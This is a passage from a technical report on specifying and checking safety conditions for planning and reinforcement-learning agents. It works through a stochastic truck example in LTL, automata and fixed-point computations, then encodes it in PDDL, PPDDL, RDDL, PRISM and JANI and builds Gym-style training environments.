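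The counter can rise by different amounts, such as 5 for a collision and 1 for a scrape. This puts all dangers on one scale, so whoever encodes the task has to justify the relative weights. The timing of the check also matters. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) compare the counter with its limit at the end of a plan and allow for actions that lower it, such as cleaning up a spill. A plan that exceeds the limit can therefore pass if later actions bring the counter back within it, but would fail if the limit applied at every step.

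### Rules about the whole run

Other rules concern the order of events. Suppose locations 1 and 3 on the truck's road are farms, and a truck that has stopped at location 1 must not stop at location 3, to keep disease from spreading. This rule has the form "never A after B", where A is x = 3 and B is x = 1. Because a sprint skips a location, the truck's current position is not enough to tell whether it has broken the rule. "Drive, Sprint" and "Sprint, Drive" can both take the truck from the start to (3, 2, 0), but only "Drive, Sprint" breaks the rule, because it stops at location 1 on the way.

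Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for such rules. Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026), in *JAXOLOTL*, a benchmark suite for agents that follow LTL instructions, give the main operators. Gφ means that φ is true at every step, Fφ that it is true at some step, and φ U ψ that φ holds until ψ does. A labelling function lists the basic propositions that are true in each state. The farm rule is

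G(x = 1 → G ¬(x = 3)).

A program can check this rule during a run with a finite automaton, a machine that reads one state at a time and remembers only which of a few internal states it is in. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on shields, which remove dangerous actions from an agent's choice, sets out the theory. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a bad prefix, a finite opening that no continuation can put right. It is a regular safety property if a deterministic finite automaton can recognise exactly the bad prefixes. Stopping at 0, 1 and then 3 is a bad prefix of the farm rule. Its automaton has three states, which a new variable m can store:

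| m | Meaning | Next value of m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has not stopped at 1 | 1 if the new x is 1, otherwise 0 |
| 1 | Has stopped at 1 | 2 if the new x is 3, otherwise 1 |
| 2 | Has broken the rule | 2 |

The failure formula gains the clause m = 2. Updates have no conditional effects, so operators that can change m must be split. Drive becomes three operators: one for arriving at location 1 with m = 0, one for arriving at location 3 with m = 1, and one for all other cases. The successful sprint becomes two operators and the failed sprint stays the same, so the truck now has six operators instead of three.

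The number of possible states triples, from 50 to 150, but far fewer can occur. The truck could previously reach 13 states from the start and can now reach 16, assuming it may drive on after breaking the rule. The policy also needs m as an input. A truck that begins at (2, 2, 0) should drive, but one that got there through location 1 has to risk a sprint, because driving would take it to the second farm.

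If a run ends as soon as it breaks the rule, m doesn't need a third value. It only needs to record whether the truck has stopped at location 1, and the failure formula can test whether m = 1 and x = 3. That gives 100 possible states. Mantenoglou and colleagues use the same method for the rule that φ may hold only after ψ has held. They add one true-or-false atom that records whether ψ has already been true, and forbid actions that would make φ true too early.

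Time limits add more states. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps. A step counter for this rule runs from 0 to 31 and then stops, which multiplies the number of states by 32. Ten "never A after B" rules, each with its own two-valued variable, multiply the number of states by 2^10 = 1,024.

Translating an LTL formula into an automaton can cause worse growth. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) reports that one standard type of deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and uses another type that is only exponential for a large part of LTL. The automaton's states are then combined with those of the task to form a product. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci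 and Marchesini, 2026) warns that this product can be exponentially larger than the original system, making formal verification infeasible for large tasks or long runs. Training is less affected because Hasanbeig and colleagues never build the whole product, and the agent only has to update the automaton's current state after each step.

An automaton can also describe the goal and the prohibitions together. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) builds one for the whole task and treats every transition into a state with no path to acceptance as a safety violation. Because it checks for paths only in the automaton, the method detects when the agent has broken a rule but not when the agent can no longer avoid breaking one. For example, the automaton may still contain a path to acceptance when the truck lacks the fuel to follow it.

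### When failure ends the run

All 29 of the truck's failure states are terminal, because both actions need fuel and an intact truck. Terminal failure states make mistakes in the analysis less likely, because the last state of a run then shows any failure, though the definition of a safe policy doesn't require them. If there were a fuel pump at x = 2, a truck could run out of fuel there, refuel and arrive at x = 4 with c = 0. A tester who inspected only last states would miss the violation.

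If a run ends when it reaches an unsafe state, the data don't show what the policy would have done next. A crashed truck that would stay put looks the same as one that would drive on with a broken axle. Counters also require runs to continue at least until the limit is reached.

Many algorithms assume that every state has an applicable action. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* satisfies this assumption by giving goal states and other terminal states an action that leads back to the same state, so a finished run repeats its last state. This convention makes every unflagged terminal state safe. If the encoding omitted the truck's fuel clause, (2, 0, 0) would count as safe because the truck could not move and so could not crash. Driving until the tank is empty would then be a safe policy from every state with c = 0.

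### Failure states, unsafe states and dead ends

A truck at (0, 3, 0) is intact and has fuel, so it is not in a failure state. The state is unsafe, though not flagged, because no policy can rule out failure. The truck must cover four positions with three units of fuel. If it only drives, it runs out of fuel at x = 3, and if it sprints, it may crash. The state is not a dead end, because the truck can reach the goal with one successful sprint and two drives.

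| Set | States in the truck example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Failure states | 29 | c = 1, or f = 0 with x ≤ 3 |
| Dead ends | 31 | The failure states, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) |
| Unsafe states | 35 | c = 1, or x + f ≤ 3 |

In this example, each set contains the one above it only because the truck has to keep moving. With the Wait action, the unsafe states shrink to the 29 failure states, because a truck with any fuel left can stand still forever. There are still 31 dead ends. A truck at (0, 1, 0) is then safe even though it is in a dead end. At (0, 3, 0), it can stay safe by waiting or try to reach the goal, but no policy does both.

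The literature uses "unsafe" in more than one sense. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) applies the word both to states that satisfy the failure condition and to states from which no safe policy exists. The truck has 29 unsafe states under the first definition and 35 under the second, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which definition each one uses.

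### Computing the unsafe states backwards

The unsafe states follow from the failure states by repeated steps backwards:

1. Let U₀ be the set of failure states.
2. Form Uₖ₊₁ by adding to Uₖ every non-goal state that has at least one applicable action and in which every such action has at least one outcome in Uₖ.
3. Stop when a round adds nothing.

Another round would leave the final set unchanged, so it is a fixed point. The rule combines "every action" with "at least one outcome" because the policy selects the action and chance determines the outcome. One can think of this as a game in which an opponent chooses the outcomes to try to cause a failure.

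For the truck, U₀ has 29 states. Sprint can always crash, so a state joins the set as soon as Drive leads into the set. The first round adds (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0), where one Drive empties the tank too early. The second adds (0, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 0), and the third adds (0, 3, 0). The fourth adds nothing, which leaves 35 unsafe states and 15 safe ones. The start state is safe because Drive leads to the safe state (1, 3, 0).

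The same calculation has a form with numbers. Let V(s) be 1 in failure states and 0 in goal states, and elsewhere let

V(s) = min over actions a of (max over outcomes s′ of a in s of V(s′)).

If the calculation starts with V = 0 in every non-failure state and applies the equation until V stops changing, V ends up as 1 in exactly the unsafe states.

*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States* gives a version that processes each unsafe state only once, marking as dangerous every action with a transition into it. When all of a state's actions are marked, the algorithm adds that state to the list of unsafe states. The running time is at worst proportional to the number of transitions, which is 40 in the truck example.

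This method fails at the first step on realistic tasks because it has to list the failure states. The test problems in that report have up to 80 integer variables bounded by 70, and a short failure formula can cover far too many states to list. Binary decision diagrams, which store large sets compactly, can hold the failure states, but after a few steps backwards they too grew large enough to exhaust the memory. Algorithms that search forwards from a single state do much better on these problems.

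### The lowest achievable failure probability

Six of the truck's 35 unsafe states carry no flag, and they are not equally bad. To compare them, replace the worst outcome in the equation with the average over outcomes, weighted by probability. Let p(s) be 1 in failure states and 0 in goal states, and elsewhere

p(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · p(s′),

where the sum runs over the outcomes s′. This is the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from s. For an intact truck short of the goal, the values are:

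| Fuel | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f = 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f = 2 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| f = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| f = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first column, a truck with four units of fuel can drive all the way, so the value is 0. With three, it must sprint once, at any point, so the value is 0.1. With two, Drive leads to (1, 1, 0), from which failure is certain. Sprint crashes with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to (2, 1, 0), where the value is also 0.1, so the total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. With one, the truck cannot reach the goal before the tank is empty, so the value is 1. None of these four states is flagged.

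Driving all the way now breaks the farm rule at location 3, and every permitted route to the goal includes a sprint. The value for (0, 4, 0) rises from 0 to 0.1, and the start state becomes unsafe.

Cycles can give the equations more than one solution. With the Wait action, the equation for (0, 1, 0) reduces to p = min(1, 1, p), which every number from 0 to 1 satisfies. The correct value is 0, because a truck that waits forever never fails. Starting with p = 0 outside the failure states and updating repeatedly gives this value. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists adapted versions of value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming as the standard ways to compute such probabilities.

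### Prohibition or a tolerated risk

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) treats safety as a hard constraint. The agent maximises its expected return but must stay within an admissible set of states at every time step. This constraint is easier to meet because each action in the paper's model has exactly one outcome. The alternative is to accept any policy whose failure probability stays below a limit.

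A prohibition, like a worst-case proof, does not depend on the probabilities, whereas the value for (0, 2, 0) rises from about 0.02 to 0.75 as a sprint's failure rate goes from 1% to 50%. An agent also tends to use whatever risk it is allowed. If the limit is 0.1, an agent that gains by arriving early will sprint once from the start to finish in three steps rather than four, even though a risk-free route exists. Small risks also add up, so a policy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on each trip has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand trips. If every step carries at least some fixed risk, failure is certain over an endless run, so a limit means little unless it applies to a stated period.

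One argument for tolerating some risk is that in states such as (0, 3, 0), no safe policy exists and a prohibition cannot rank the remaining choices. Real systems may always be in this position. If Drive also had a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, all 16 states in which the truck can move would be unsafe, including the start, where the best policy would fail about four times in a million. Tolerance is also more practical, according to Marzari and colleagues, because estimating the likelihood of an unsafe action scales to larger networks than checking every possible input.

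The two positions overlap. In a finite task, p(s) is 0 exactly when a safe policy exists from s, so a policy that minimises the failure probability everywhere already obeys the prohibition wherever that is possible. The positions still differ on whether to take a risk in exchange for something else, such as speed, when a safe route is open, and on how far to trust the probabilities. A report that a policy satisfies a safety rule should therefore give the probability threshold. Hasanbeig and colleagues, whose algorithm looks for the policy with the highest probability of satisfying a rule, define satisfaction as any probability above 0. By that standard, sprinting twice from (0, 2, 0) satisfies the truck's safety rule, and would still do so if sprints failed 99% of the time.

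## The formal languages

A planner, training program or prover can use the truck's guards, updates and failure formula only if they are written in a language it can read. Planning researchers mostly use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) and two probabilistic relatives, PPDDL and RDDL. Researchers in probabilistic model checking use PRISM and JANI. A model checker computes whether a model satisfies a property, or how likely the property is to hold. These languages differ in where the failure condition goes, which affects the questions a tool can answer about it.

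### PDDL and constraints on whole runs

Drew McDermott and colleagues developed PDDL for the first International Planning Competition in 1998. A PDDL task consists of a domain and a problem. The domain lists predicates and actions, with parameters in place of particular objects. The problem lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The truck's domain would describe driving and sprinting on any road, and its problem would describe a road with five positions. For a road with 500 positions, only the problem would change.

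Predicates are either true or false. PDDL2.1, the language of the 2002 competition, added actions with durations. It also added numeric fluents, which are state variables with numbers as values. If the truck's fuel is a fluent (f), a precondition can contain `(>= (f) 1)` and an effect can contain `(decrease (f) 1)`. Fluents have no built-in upper or lower limit, so only the guards keep the truck's state space finite.

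Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, added constraints on the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through. These are the main ones:

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (always φ) | φ is true in every state, including the first and the last |
| (sometime φ) | φ is true in at least one state |
| (at-most-once φ) | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch |
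| (sometime-before φ ψ) | Before any state in which φ is true, there is a state in which ψ is true |
| (sometime-after φ ψ) | Whenever φ is true, ψ is true then or later |
| (within t φ) | φ is true in some state no later than time t |

For example, `(sometime-before (at p3) (at p1))` allows a truck to stop at location 3 only if it has already stopped at location 1. The plan "Drive, Sprint" satisfies this constraint and "Sprint, Drive" violates it. "Sprint, Sprint" also satisfies it, because the truck never stops at location 3.

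Constraints can go in the problem or in the domain. Gerevini and Long allowed them in the domain because some rules, such as legal requirements and operating procedures, are not physical limits but apply to every valid plan. The truck's failure condition becomes a constraint that it must never hold:

```
(:constraints
  (always (and (not (crashed))
               (or (at p4) (not (fuel l0))))))
```

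Here p4 is the last position and l0 is the empty fuel level. The second line requires the truck to be intact in every state. The third requires the truck to be at the last position or to have some fuel left.

The constraint is slightly stricter than the failure condition in a reach-avoid property, because it also covers any states after the first goal state.

PDDL3 does not allow free nesting of temporal operators such as "always". The rule that a truck must not stop at the second farm after the first needs one "always" inside another, so it cannot be copied directly into PDDL3. Action preconditions cannot contain these operators either. An encoder can still add a variable that records whether the truck has stopped at the first farm.

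Constraints can also be soft. A plan that violates a soft constraint, called a preference, is still valid but incurs a penalty, which the encoder sets as a weight in the plan's overall score. An encoder who writes "never crash" as a preference therefore allows a planner to accept a crash in exchange for a benefit such as a shorter trip.

planning.wiki, a reference site for PDDL, rates planner support for constraints as medium and their usage as low. There is also a gap in the definition. Gerevini and Long define a valid plan by the single sequence of states it generates, which leaves open what a constraint means when a sprint can have two outcomes.

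### The truck in PPDDL

PPDDL, the probabilistic version of PDDL, extends PDDL2.1 and does not have PDDL3's constraints. Younes, Littman and colleagues created it for the 2004 competition, as they describe in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (2005). Its main addition is the effect `(probabilistic p1 e1 … pk ek)`, in which each effect ei occurs with probability pi. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, nothing changes in the remaining cases.

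This is a PPDDL domain with the truck's Sprint action:

```
(define (domain truck)
  (:requirements :typing :negative-preconditions
                 :probabilistic-effects)
  (:types place level)
  (:predicates (at ?p - place) (fuel ?l - level)
               (next ?p ?q - place) (below ?l ?m - level)
               (crashed))
  (:action sprint
    :parameters (?p ?q ?r - place ?l ?m - level)
    :precondition (and (at ?p) (next ?p ?q) (next ?q ?r)
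                       (fuel ?m) (below ?l ?m)
                       (not (crashed)))
    :effect (and (not (fuel ?m)) (fuel ?l)
                 (probabilistic
                   0.9 (and (not (at ?p)) (at ?r))
                   0.1 (crashed)))))
```

- `:requirements` lists the language features in the file, so that a planner can reject a file it does not support.
- `:types` declares two kinds of object, places on the road and fuel levels.
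- `:predicates` declares what can be true. The facts `next` and `below` never change. They record which place follows which, and which fuel level is one unit lower than another. The predicate `crashed` is the safety flag.
- `:parameters` gives the action three places and two fuel levels.
- `:precondition` replaces the guard. The truck must have two more places ahead of it, which is the same as x ≤ 2. Its fuel level must have another level below it, which is the same as f ≥ 1. It must also be intact.
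- `:effect` first lowers the fuel, which happens whether or not the sprint succeeds. The truck then moves two places with probability 0.9 and crashes with probability 0.1.

The problem lists places p0 to p4, levels l0 to l4 and the facts about their order. It also gives the initial facts `(at p0)` and `(fuel l4)`. The goal is:

```
(:goal (and (at p4) (not (crashed))))
```

Younes and colleagues use the same pattern in an example in which one of two packages contains a bomb. Dunking the right package in a toilet defuses the bomb, but each dunk has a 5% chance of clogging the toilet. The goal is a defused bomb and an unclogged toilet.

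A flag in the goal works as a safety condition only if nothing can clear it. The truck's goal covers the fuel clause too, because a truck without fuel can never reach p4.

By default, a planner maximises the probability of reaching the goal. For the truck, this is the same as minimising the probability of failure, because every run ends in either the goal or failure. The two objectives would differ if the truck could wait forever.

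PPDDL can also ask about failure directly, if the encoder writes a second problem with the failure formula as its "goal" and tells the planner to avoid it:

```
(:goal (or (crashed) (and (fuel l0) (not (at p4)))))
(:metric minimize (goal-achieved))
```

(This formula also needs the requirement `:disjunctive-preconditions`.) The answer is 0 if the truck starts as usual and 0.19 if it starts with two units of fuel.

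PPDDL has a built-in fluent for the total reward, which effects can raise or lower. Preconditions and conditions on effects cannot refer to it, so planners do not need to include it in the state. A domain can therefore use the reward to penalise each scrape on the truck, but not to count scrapes and stop the truck after two.

The 2004 competition used only part of the language. It ruled out numeric preconditions (Younes and Littman, 2004, *IPC 2004 Probabilistic Planning Track*), which is one reason to write the truck's fuel levels as objects. The best planner overall ignored the probabilities, made an ordinary plan and replanned when something unexpected happened. Younes and colleagues attribute its success mainly to the large share of test problems that were ordinary planning tasks with added noise. Such a planner would be poorly suited to the truck task. If it assumed that sprints succeed,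 its shortest plan would be two sprints, and it could not replan after a crash.

### RDDL

In PDDL and PPDDL, an action lists what it changes and everything else stays the same. RDDL, the Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language, instead has a function for each variable that gives its next value or a probability distribution over that value. All variables update at the same time. pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Lab AAAI 2024 Part 1* (2024) dates the language to 2010 and traces it to the PDDL family and dynamic Bayesian networks, which describe how the probability of each variable's next value depends on the current values.

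For the truck, the functions would be as follows, where a prime marks the next value:

- slip is true with probability 0.1 if the truck sprints, and false otherwise.
- x′ is x + 1 after Drive, x + 2 after a Sprint without a slip, and x otherwise.
- f′ is f − 1 after Drive or Sprint, and f otherwise.
- c′ is 1 if c is already 1 or slip is true, and 0 otherwise.

The variable slip is necessary because separate functions update the position and the crash flag, and both must use the same sprint outcome. If x instead rose by 2 with probability 0.9 and c independently became 1 with probability 0.1, the truck would both move forward and crash in 9% of sprints, and do neither in another 9%. PPDDL avoids this because each outcome in a probabilistic effect can contain several changes. When Younes and colleagues translate PPDDL into a dynamic Bayesian network, they must add a variable like slip for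 each probabilistic effect.

RDDL is most useful when many things happen at once. If 26 trucks can each drive, sprint or stay put in every step, there are 3^26, or about 2.5 trillion, combinations of actions. RDDL can give each truck its own action variables and use the same functions for all of them. An event that no action causes, such as a change in the weather, needs only one function in RDDL, while in PPDDL it would have to appear in the effect of every action.

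RDDL has no separate language for questions about runs. An encoder can subtract a penalty from the reward when the truck fails, or write a constraint on states and actions. *Tutorial 12 RDDL and Probabilistic Planning*, written for users of the robot planning framework ROSPlan, recommends first testing a description in PROST, a planner that reads RDDL, because a mistake in the description can crash the parser.

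### PRISM

PRISM is the name of a model checker and of its input language. According to the manual of PRISM, the tool handles Markov decision processes, Markov chains and several kinds of timed and partially observable models. A model consists of modules, each with variables and guarded commands. The whole truck fits in a few lines:

```
mdp
module truck
  x : [0..4] init 0;
  f : [0..4] init 4;
  c : [0..1] init 0;
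  [drive]  x<=3 & f>=1 & c=0 -> (x'=x+1) & (f'=f-1);
  [sprint] x<=2 & f>=1 & c=0 ->
      0.9:(x'=x+2)&(f'=f-1) + 0.1:(f'=f-1)&(c'=1);
endmodule
label "goal" = x=4 & c=0;
label "fail" = c=1 | (f=0 & x<=3);
```

Each command has an action name in square brackets, a guard before the arrow and updates after it. The plus sign separates outcomes, each with its probability in front. The failure condition is a label, which names a formula but doesn't affect how the truck moves.

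Questions about the label go in separate queries. Many of them use probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which combines temporal operators such as F ("at some point") and U ("until") with conditions on probabilities. These queries have the following answers in the truck's start state:

| Query | Meaning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pmin=? [ F "fail" ] | Lowest failure probability of any policy | 0 |
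| Pmax=? [ F "fail" ] | Highest failure probability of any policy | 0.19 |
| Pmax=? [ !"fail" U "goal" ] | Highest probability of reaching the goal without failing first | 1 |
| P<=0.1 [ F "fail" ] | Does every policy fail with probability at most 0.1? | No |

The last answer is "no" because one policy sprints twice. A user who wants to know whether some policy stays within the limit should compare Pmin with 0.1.

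Modules run in parallel. If several contain commands with the same action name, they carry out that action together. PRISM has no objects, so modelling 26 trucks takes 26 modules, although a module can be defined by copying another and renaming its variables. PRISM also has no loops or other control structures, so imitating one requires an extra variable to track the current step. Storm, another model checker, supports almost all of the PRISM language.

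### The truck in JANI

In *JANI* (2017), Budde, Dehnert and colleagues proposed a common format for probabilistic model checkers, many of which had their own input languages. They argued that earlier standards failed because they were hard to implement, arrived after tools had settled on other languages, or tried to serve too many purposes. JANI therefore takes most of its concepts from PRISM and stores them in JSON, a simple text format that most programming languages can already read. The core specification fits on five printed pages.

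A JANI model is a network of automata. Each automaton has locations, and edges lead from one location to another. The truck needs only one location, "road", because its variables contain everything else. This is the declaration of x:

```
{ "name": "x", "initial-value": 0,
  "type": { "kind": "bounded", "base": "int",
            "lower-bound": 0, "upper-bound": 4 } }
```

The first line gives the name and initial value, and the other two limit x to integers from 0 to 4. The declarations of f and c have the same form. Sprint is a single edge:

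```
{ "location": "road",
  "action": "sprint",
  "guard": { "exp":
    { "op": "∧",
      "left": { "op": "≤", "left": "x", "right": 2 },
      "right": { "op": "∧",
        "left": { "op": "≤", "left": 1, "right": "f" },
        "right": { "op": "=", "left": "c", "right": 0 } } } },
  "destinations": [
    { "location": "road",
      "probability": { "exp": 0.9 },
      "assignments": [
        { "ref": "x",
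          "value": { "op": "+", "left": "x", "right": 2 } },
        { "ref": "f",
          "value": { "op": "-", "left": "f", "right": 1 } } ] },
    { "location": "road",
      "probability": { "exp": 0.1 },
      "assignments": [
        { "ref": "f",
          "value": { "op": "-", "left": "f", "right": 1 } },
        { "ref": "c", "value": 1 } ] } ] }
```

The first two lines give the edge's starting location and action label. The guard joins x ≤ 2, 1 ≤ f and c = 0 with two "and" operators. JANI stores expressions as trees, with an operator and its left and right sides, so a tool doesn't need to parse formulas such as "x <= 2 & f >= 1".

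The two destinations are the possible outcomes. Both lead back to "road", and both have assignments that lower f by 1. The outcome with probability 0.9 also raises x by 2, and the outcome with probability 0.1 also sets c to 1. In the guard–label–update form, the same action is written as two operators with a shared label.

The failure condition goes in the model's list of properties:

```
{ "name": "lowest-failure-probability",
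  "expression": {
    "op": "filter", "fun": "max",
    "states": { "op": "initial" },
    "values": { "op": "Pmin", "exp":
      { "op": "U", "left": true, "right":
        { "op": "∨",
          "left": { "op": "=", "left": "c", "right": 1 },
          "right": { "op": "∧",
            "left": { "op": "=", "left": "f", "right": 0 },
            "right": { "op": "≤", "left": "x", "right": 3 }
          } } } } } }
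```

The name is followed by a filter, which selects the initial states and returns the highest value among them. The truck has only one initial state, so the filter returns that state's value. "Pmin" denotes the lowest probability that any policy can achieve. "U" with "true" on its left means that the formula on its right holds at some point. The remaining lines contain that formula, which is true when c = 1 or when both f = 0 and x ≤ 3.

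If the truck could keep moving after it reached the goal, the property would need "not yet at the goal" in place of "true" to match the reach-avoid definition exactly. A fixed policy leaves no choice to minimise over, so the property gives that policy's failure probability.

Writing JANI by hand is tedious, and Budde and colleagues do not expect people to do it. Köhl's (2020) exporter puts each guard and probability under the key "exp", which the simplified example in *JANI* leaves out. The exporter also treats ≥ as an optional feature that a file must declare before using it, so the guard above uses 1 ≤ f instead of f ≥ 1.

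Several automata can take part in one action. A list called a synchronisation vector specifies which automata move together and under which labels. Assignments can also be ordered, so that one automaton can react to a value another has just changed.

This lets the encoder add the farm rule without splitting the truck's operators. A second automaton stores m, the variable that tracks the rule. The automaton has one edge for Drive and one for Sprint, and each edge updates m after the truck has updated x. The original edges stay the same.

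Budde and colleagues tested whether JANI's extra features slow down a model checker. They measured how long Storm took to build models from four PRISM benchmarks and from the JANI versions of the same benchmarks, using two methods of storing the states. The times for the two formats differed by at most about 10%.

### Comparing the languages

Software support often matters as much as the language itself. For example, a Gym-style interface lets a learning program act in a model one step at a time. PDDLGym provides one for PDDL, pyRDDLGym for RDDL, and the Python library Momba for JANI. *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (Klauck, 2022) adapts heuristic search, a standard planning method, to answer model-checking questions. The resulting program, Modysh, outperformed leading model checkers on very large state spaces.

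| | PDDL family | RDDL | PRISM | JANI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and lifting (actions with parameters) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Numbers | Numeric fluents from PDDL2.1 | Integers and reals | Bounded integers | Bounded integers, other integers and reals |
| Probability | In PPDDL, by outcome | By variable | By outcome | By outcome |
| Concurrency | Overlapping actions in PDDL2.1, none in PPDDL | All variables change together | Modules share action names | Automata with synchronisation vectors |
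| Safety condition | Predicate in the goal, or PDDL3 constraint | Penalty or constraint | Label and query | Property |
| Planners | Many, including Fast Downward | PROST | After translation | Modysh, others after translation |
| Model checkers | After translation | None of those named here | PRISM, Storm | Storm and others, PRISM after translation |
| Training interface | PDDLGym | pyRDDLGym | Momba, after translation | Momba |

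### Translating between PDDL and JANI

The website of the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set lists translators between PPDDL and JANI. The script ppddl2jani translates a PPDDL domain and problem into JANI, and jani2ppddl translates Markov decision processes written in a restricted form of JANI into PPDDL. A translation should preserve the possible transitions between states and their probabilities, so the lowest failure probability from the truck's start should be 0 in either language.

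Translating PPDDL into JANI loses the objects. JANI has no actions with parameters, so each combination of objects needs its own edge. The truck's two actions become 28 edges, 16 for Drive and 12 for Sprint. If each edge has its own label, a neural policy needs 28 outputs instead of two. Each JANI file also covers only one problem, so a longer road needs another translation.

The PPDDL version does not specify that fuel level l3 means the number 3, so a direct translation also cannot recover the condition x + f ≥ 4, which holds in the states from which the truck can safely drive to the goal.

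Arithmetic is the main obstacle to translating JANI into PPDDL. True-or-false facts can represent x + 2 only as a table of cases, and users of jani2ppddl have to list the model's arithmetic expressions in a configuration file. A JANI file can contain many properties, but a PPDDL problem has one objective, so asking separately about failure requires another problem.

Sets of start states can also be awkward to express in PPDDL. In JANI, one formula can include every state with an intact truck and x + f ≥ 4. PPDDL uses a probability distribution over initial states, so the encoder would have to list all 15 of these states and choose a probability for each. These probabilities affect the average failure probability but not whether a failure is possible.

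### Why different researchers use different languages

Most of the work in this report on proving learned policies safe uses JANI. It suits this work because start, goal and failure conditions are formulas over bounded integers, which a constraint solver can use almost unchanged. The same file can also serve as a training environment and as input for existing model checkers. Putrich and colleagues take inputs for their policies from the conditions in the JANI files.

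The shared choice of JANI also partly reflects the tools and benchmarks of one research community. Putrich and colleagues, Klauck and the developer of Momba's exporter all worked at Saarland University, and Klauck co-wrote a 2020 paper, *Let's Learn Their Language?*, whose subtitle calls for planning with the automata languages of model checking. Their choice is therefore weak evidence that JANI is the best language for the purpose. PRISM can express the truck's guards and failure formula just as well. JANI's main advantages are that more tools can exchange models written in it and that many such models are available. *The Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set* contains planning problems, industrial case studies and biological models, all in JANI.

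JANI lacks objects, which researchers need if they want one policy to handle tasks of different sizes. For example, the graph networks that Jeon and colleagues train have a node for each object. PDDL also separates a domain from its problems, so researchers have a clear way to test generalisation by training on some problems from a domain and testing on others.

Language-model researchers use PDDL for similar reasons, and because its tools can produce training data automatically. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety rules, written as PDDL3 constraints, to four domains that already had problem generators. In the block-stacking domain, for example, a supporting block must be in place before the blocks that rest on it. A PDDL3 constraint can cover every block without naming any of them, so the same rule can apply to 5 blocks or 50. The OPTIC planner solved the problems,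 and the VAL program checked each plan against the actions and the constraints. The checked plans became training examples for a language model.

A policy trained this way may work on problems of many sizes, but a safety proof based on a JANI file covers only the size in that file. If someone adds a block, the proof has to start again, even if the policy has not changed.

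## Training an agent on the model

A JANI or PDDL file only describes the truck. To practise, an agent needs an environment, which is a program that tracks the current state, carries out the action the agent picks and returns the result. Most reinforcement learning software is written for the interface of OpenAI Gym, a toolkit from 2016. The interface's main functions are reset, which begins an episode, and step, which carries out one action.

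### Reset and step

For an encoding with start, goal and failure formulas φ₀, φG and φF, the two functions look like this:

```
reset():
    s := a state drawn from those that satisfy φ₀
    return s

step(a):
    if no operator with label a applies in s:
        treat a as inapplicable
    choose one outcome of a, according to the probabilities
    s := s with the new values from that outcome's update
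    if s satisfies φF: return s, -C, finished
    if s satisfies φG: return s, +1, finished
    return s, 0, not finished
```

The designer chooses the penalty C. The failure test comes before the goal test because a state that satisfies both formulas counts as a failure.

In the truck example, `reset` returns the state (0, 4, 0). If the agent then calls `step(Sprint)`, the program draws a random number. Nine times in ten, it returns the state (2, 3, 0), a reward of 0 and "not finished". Otherwise, it returns the state (0, 3, 1), a reward of −C and "finished". Tasks that can run forever also need a limit on the number of steps.

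Drawing a start state takes some care if φ₀ covers many states. Suppose the truck could start anywhere short of the goal with enough fuel to drive the rest of the way. Ten of the 50 states qualify, so a program that draws random states until one qualifies needs five tries on average. In a task with 10^15 states, it might never find one, so a constraint solver would have to supply the start states. The choice of start states also determines which parts of the task the agent practises.

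### Three tools that build environments

MoGym (2022), an extension of the Momba library, builds a training environment from a JANI model and one of its reach-avoid properties. The agent controls one automaton in the model. It can select that automaton's edges by number or by label, and it can observe the global variables, the global variables plus the automaton's own, or all variables. According to Momba's documentation, the agent by default selects edges by number and observes only the global variables.

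Both defaults can cause problems. If the encoder wrote the two outcomes of a sprint as separate edges, an agent that selects edges by number could choose the outcome as well as the action. If a second automaton tracks the farm rule in its own variable, the agent cannot see whether the truck has already stopped at the first farm.

MoGym treats a state as bad if it violates the property, or if it is not a goal and has no outgoing transitions. An agent would be penalized for running out of fuel at x = 2 even if the encoding omitted the fuel clause. In that case, a safety analysis that lets stuck states repeat forever would classify the same state as safe.

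The developers of MoGym trained neural networks on four models with deep Q-learning, which replaces the Q-learning table with a network. On a model of a car crossing a city, training took about a minute on a laptop. The best network reached its destination in an estimated 86.57% of runs, with a margin of error of one percentage point, and the best possible policy does so in 86.45%. On Racetrack, where a vehicle must cross a grid without crashing, training took 22 minutes and the best network succeeded in 97.30% of runs, against an optimum of 99.99%. Training failed on the other two models, of elevators and a communication protocol. The developers suspect that the agent had too many actions to choose from in these models.

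They also saved the network every 1,000 episodes and estimated how often each saved network reached the goal. On Racetrack, the average training return levelled off, but some of the saved networks were close to optimal while others reached the goal only about 20% of the time. A steady training curve is therefore a poor guide to which network to keep, and each network needs separate statistical checks.

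*PDDLGym* (Silver and Chitnis, 2020) does the same for PDDL. Each reset picks a problem at random from a list, and a second list can test whether the policy generalises. The agent sees the objects, the goal and all true facts.

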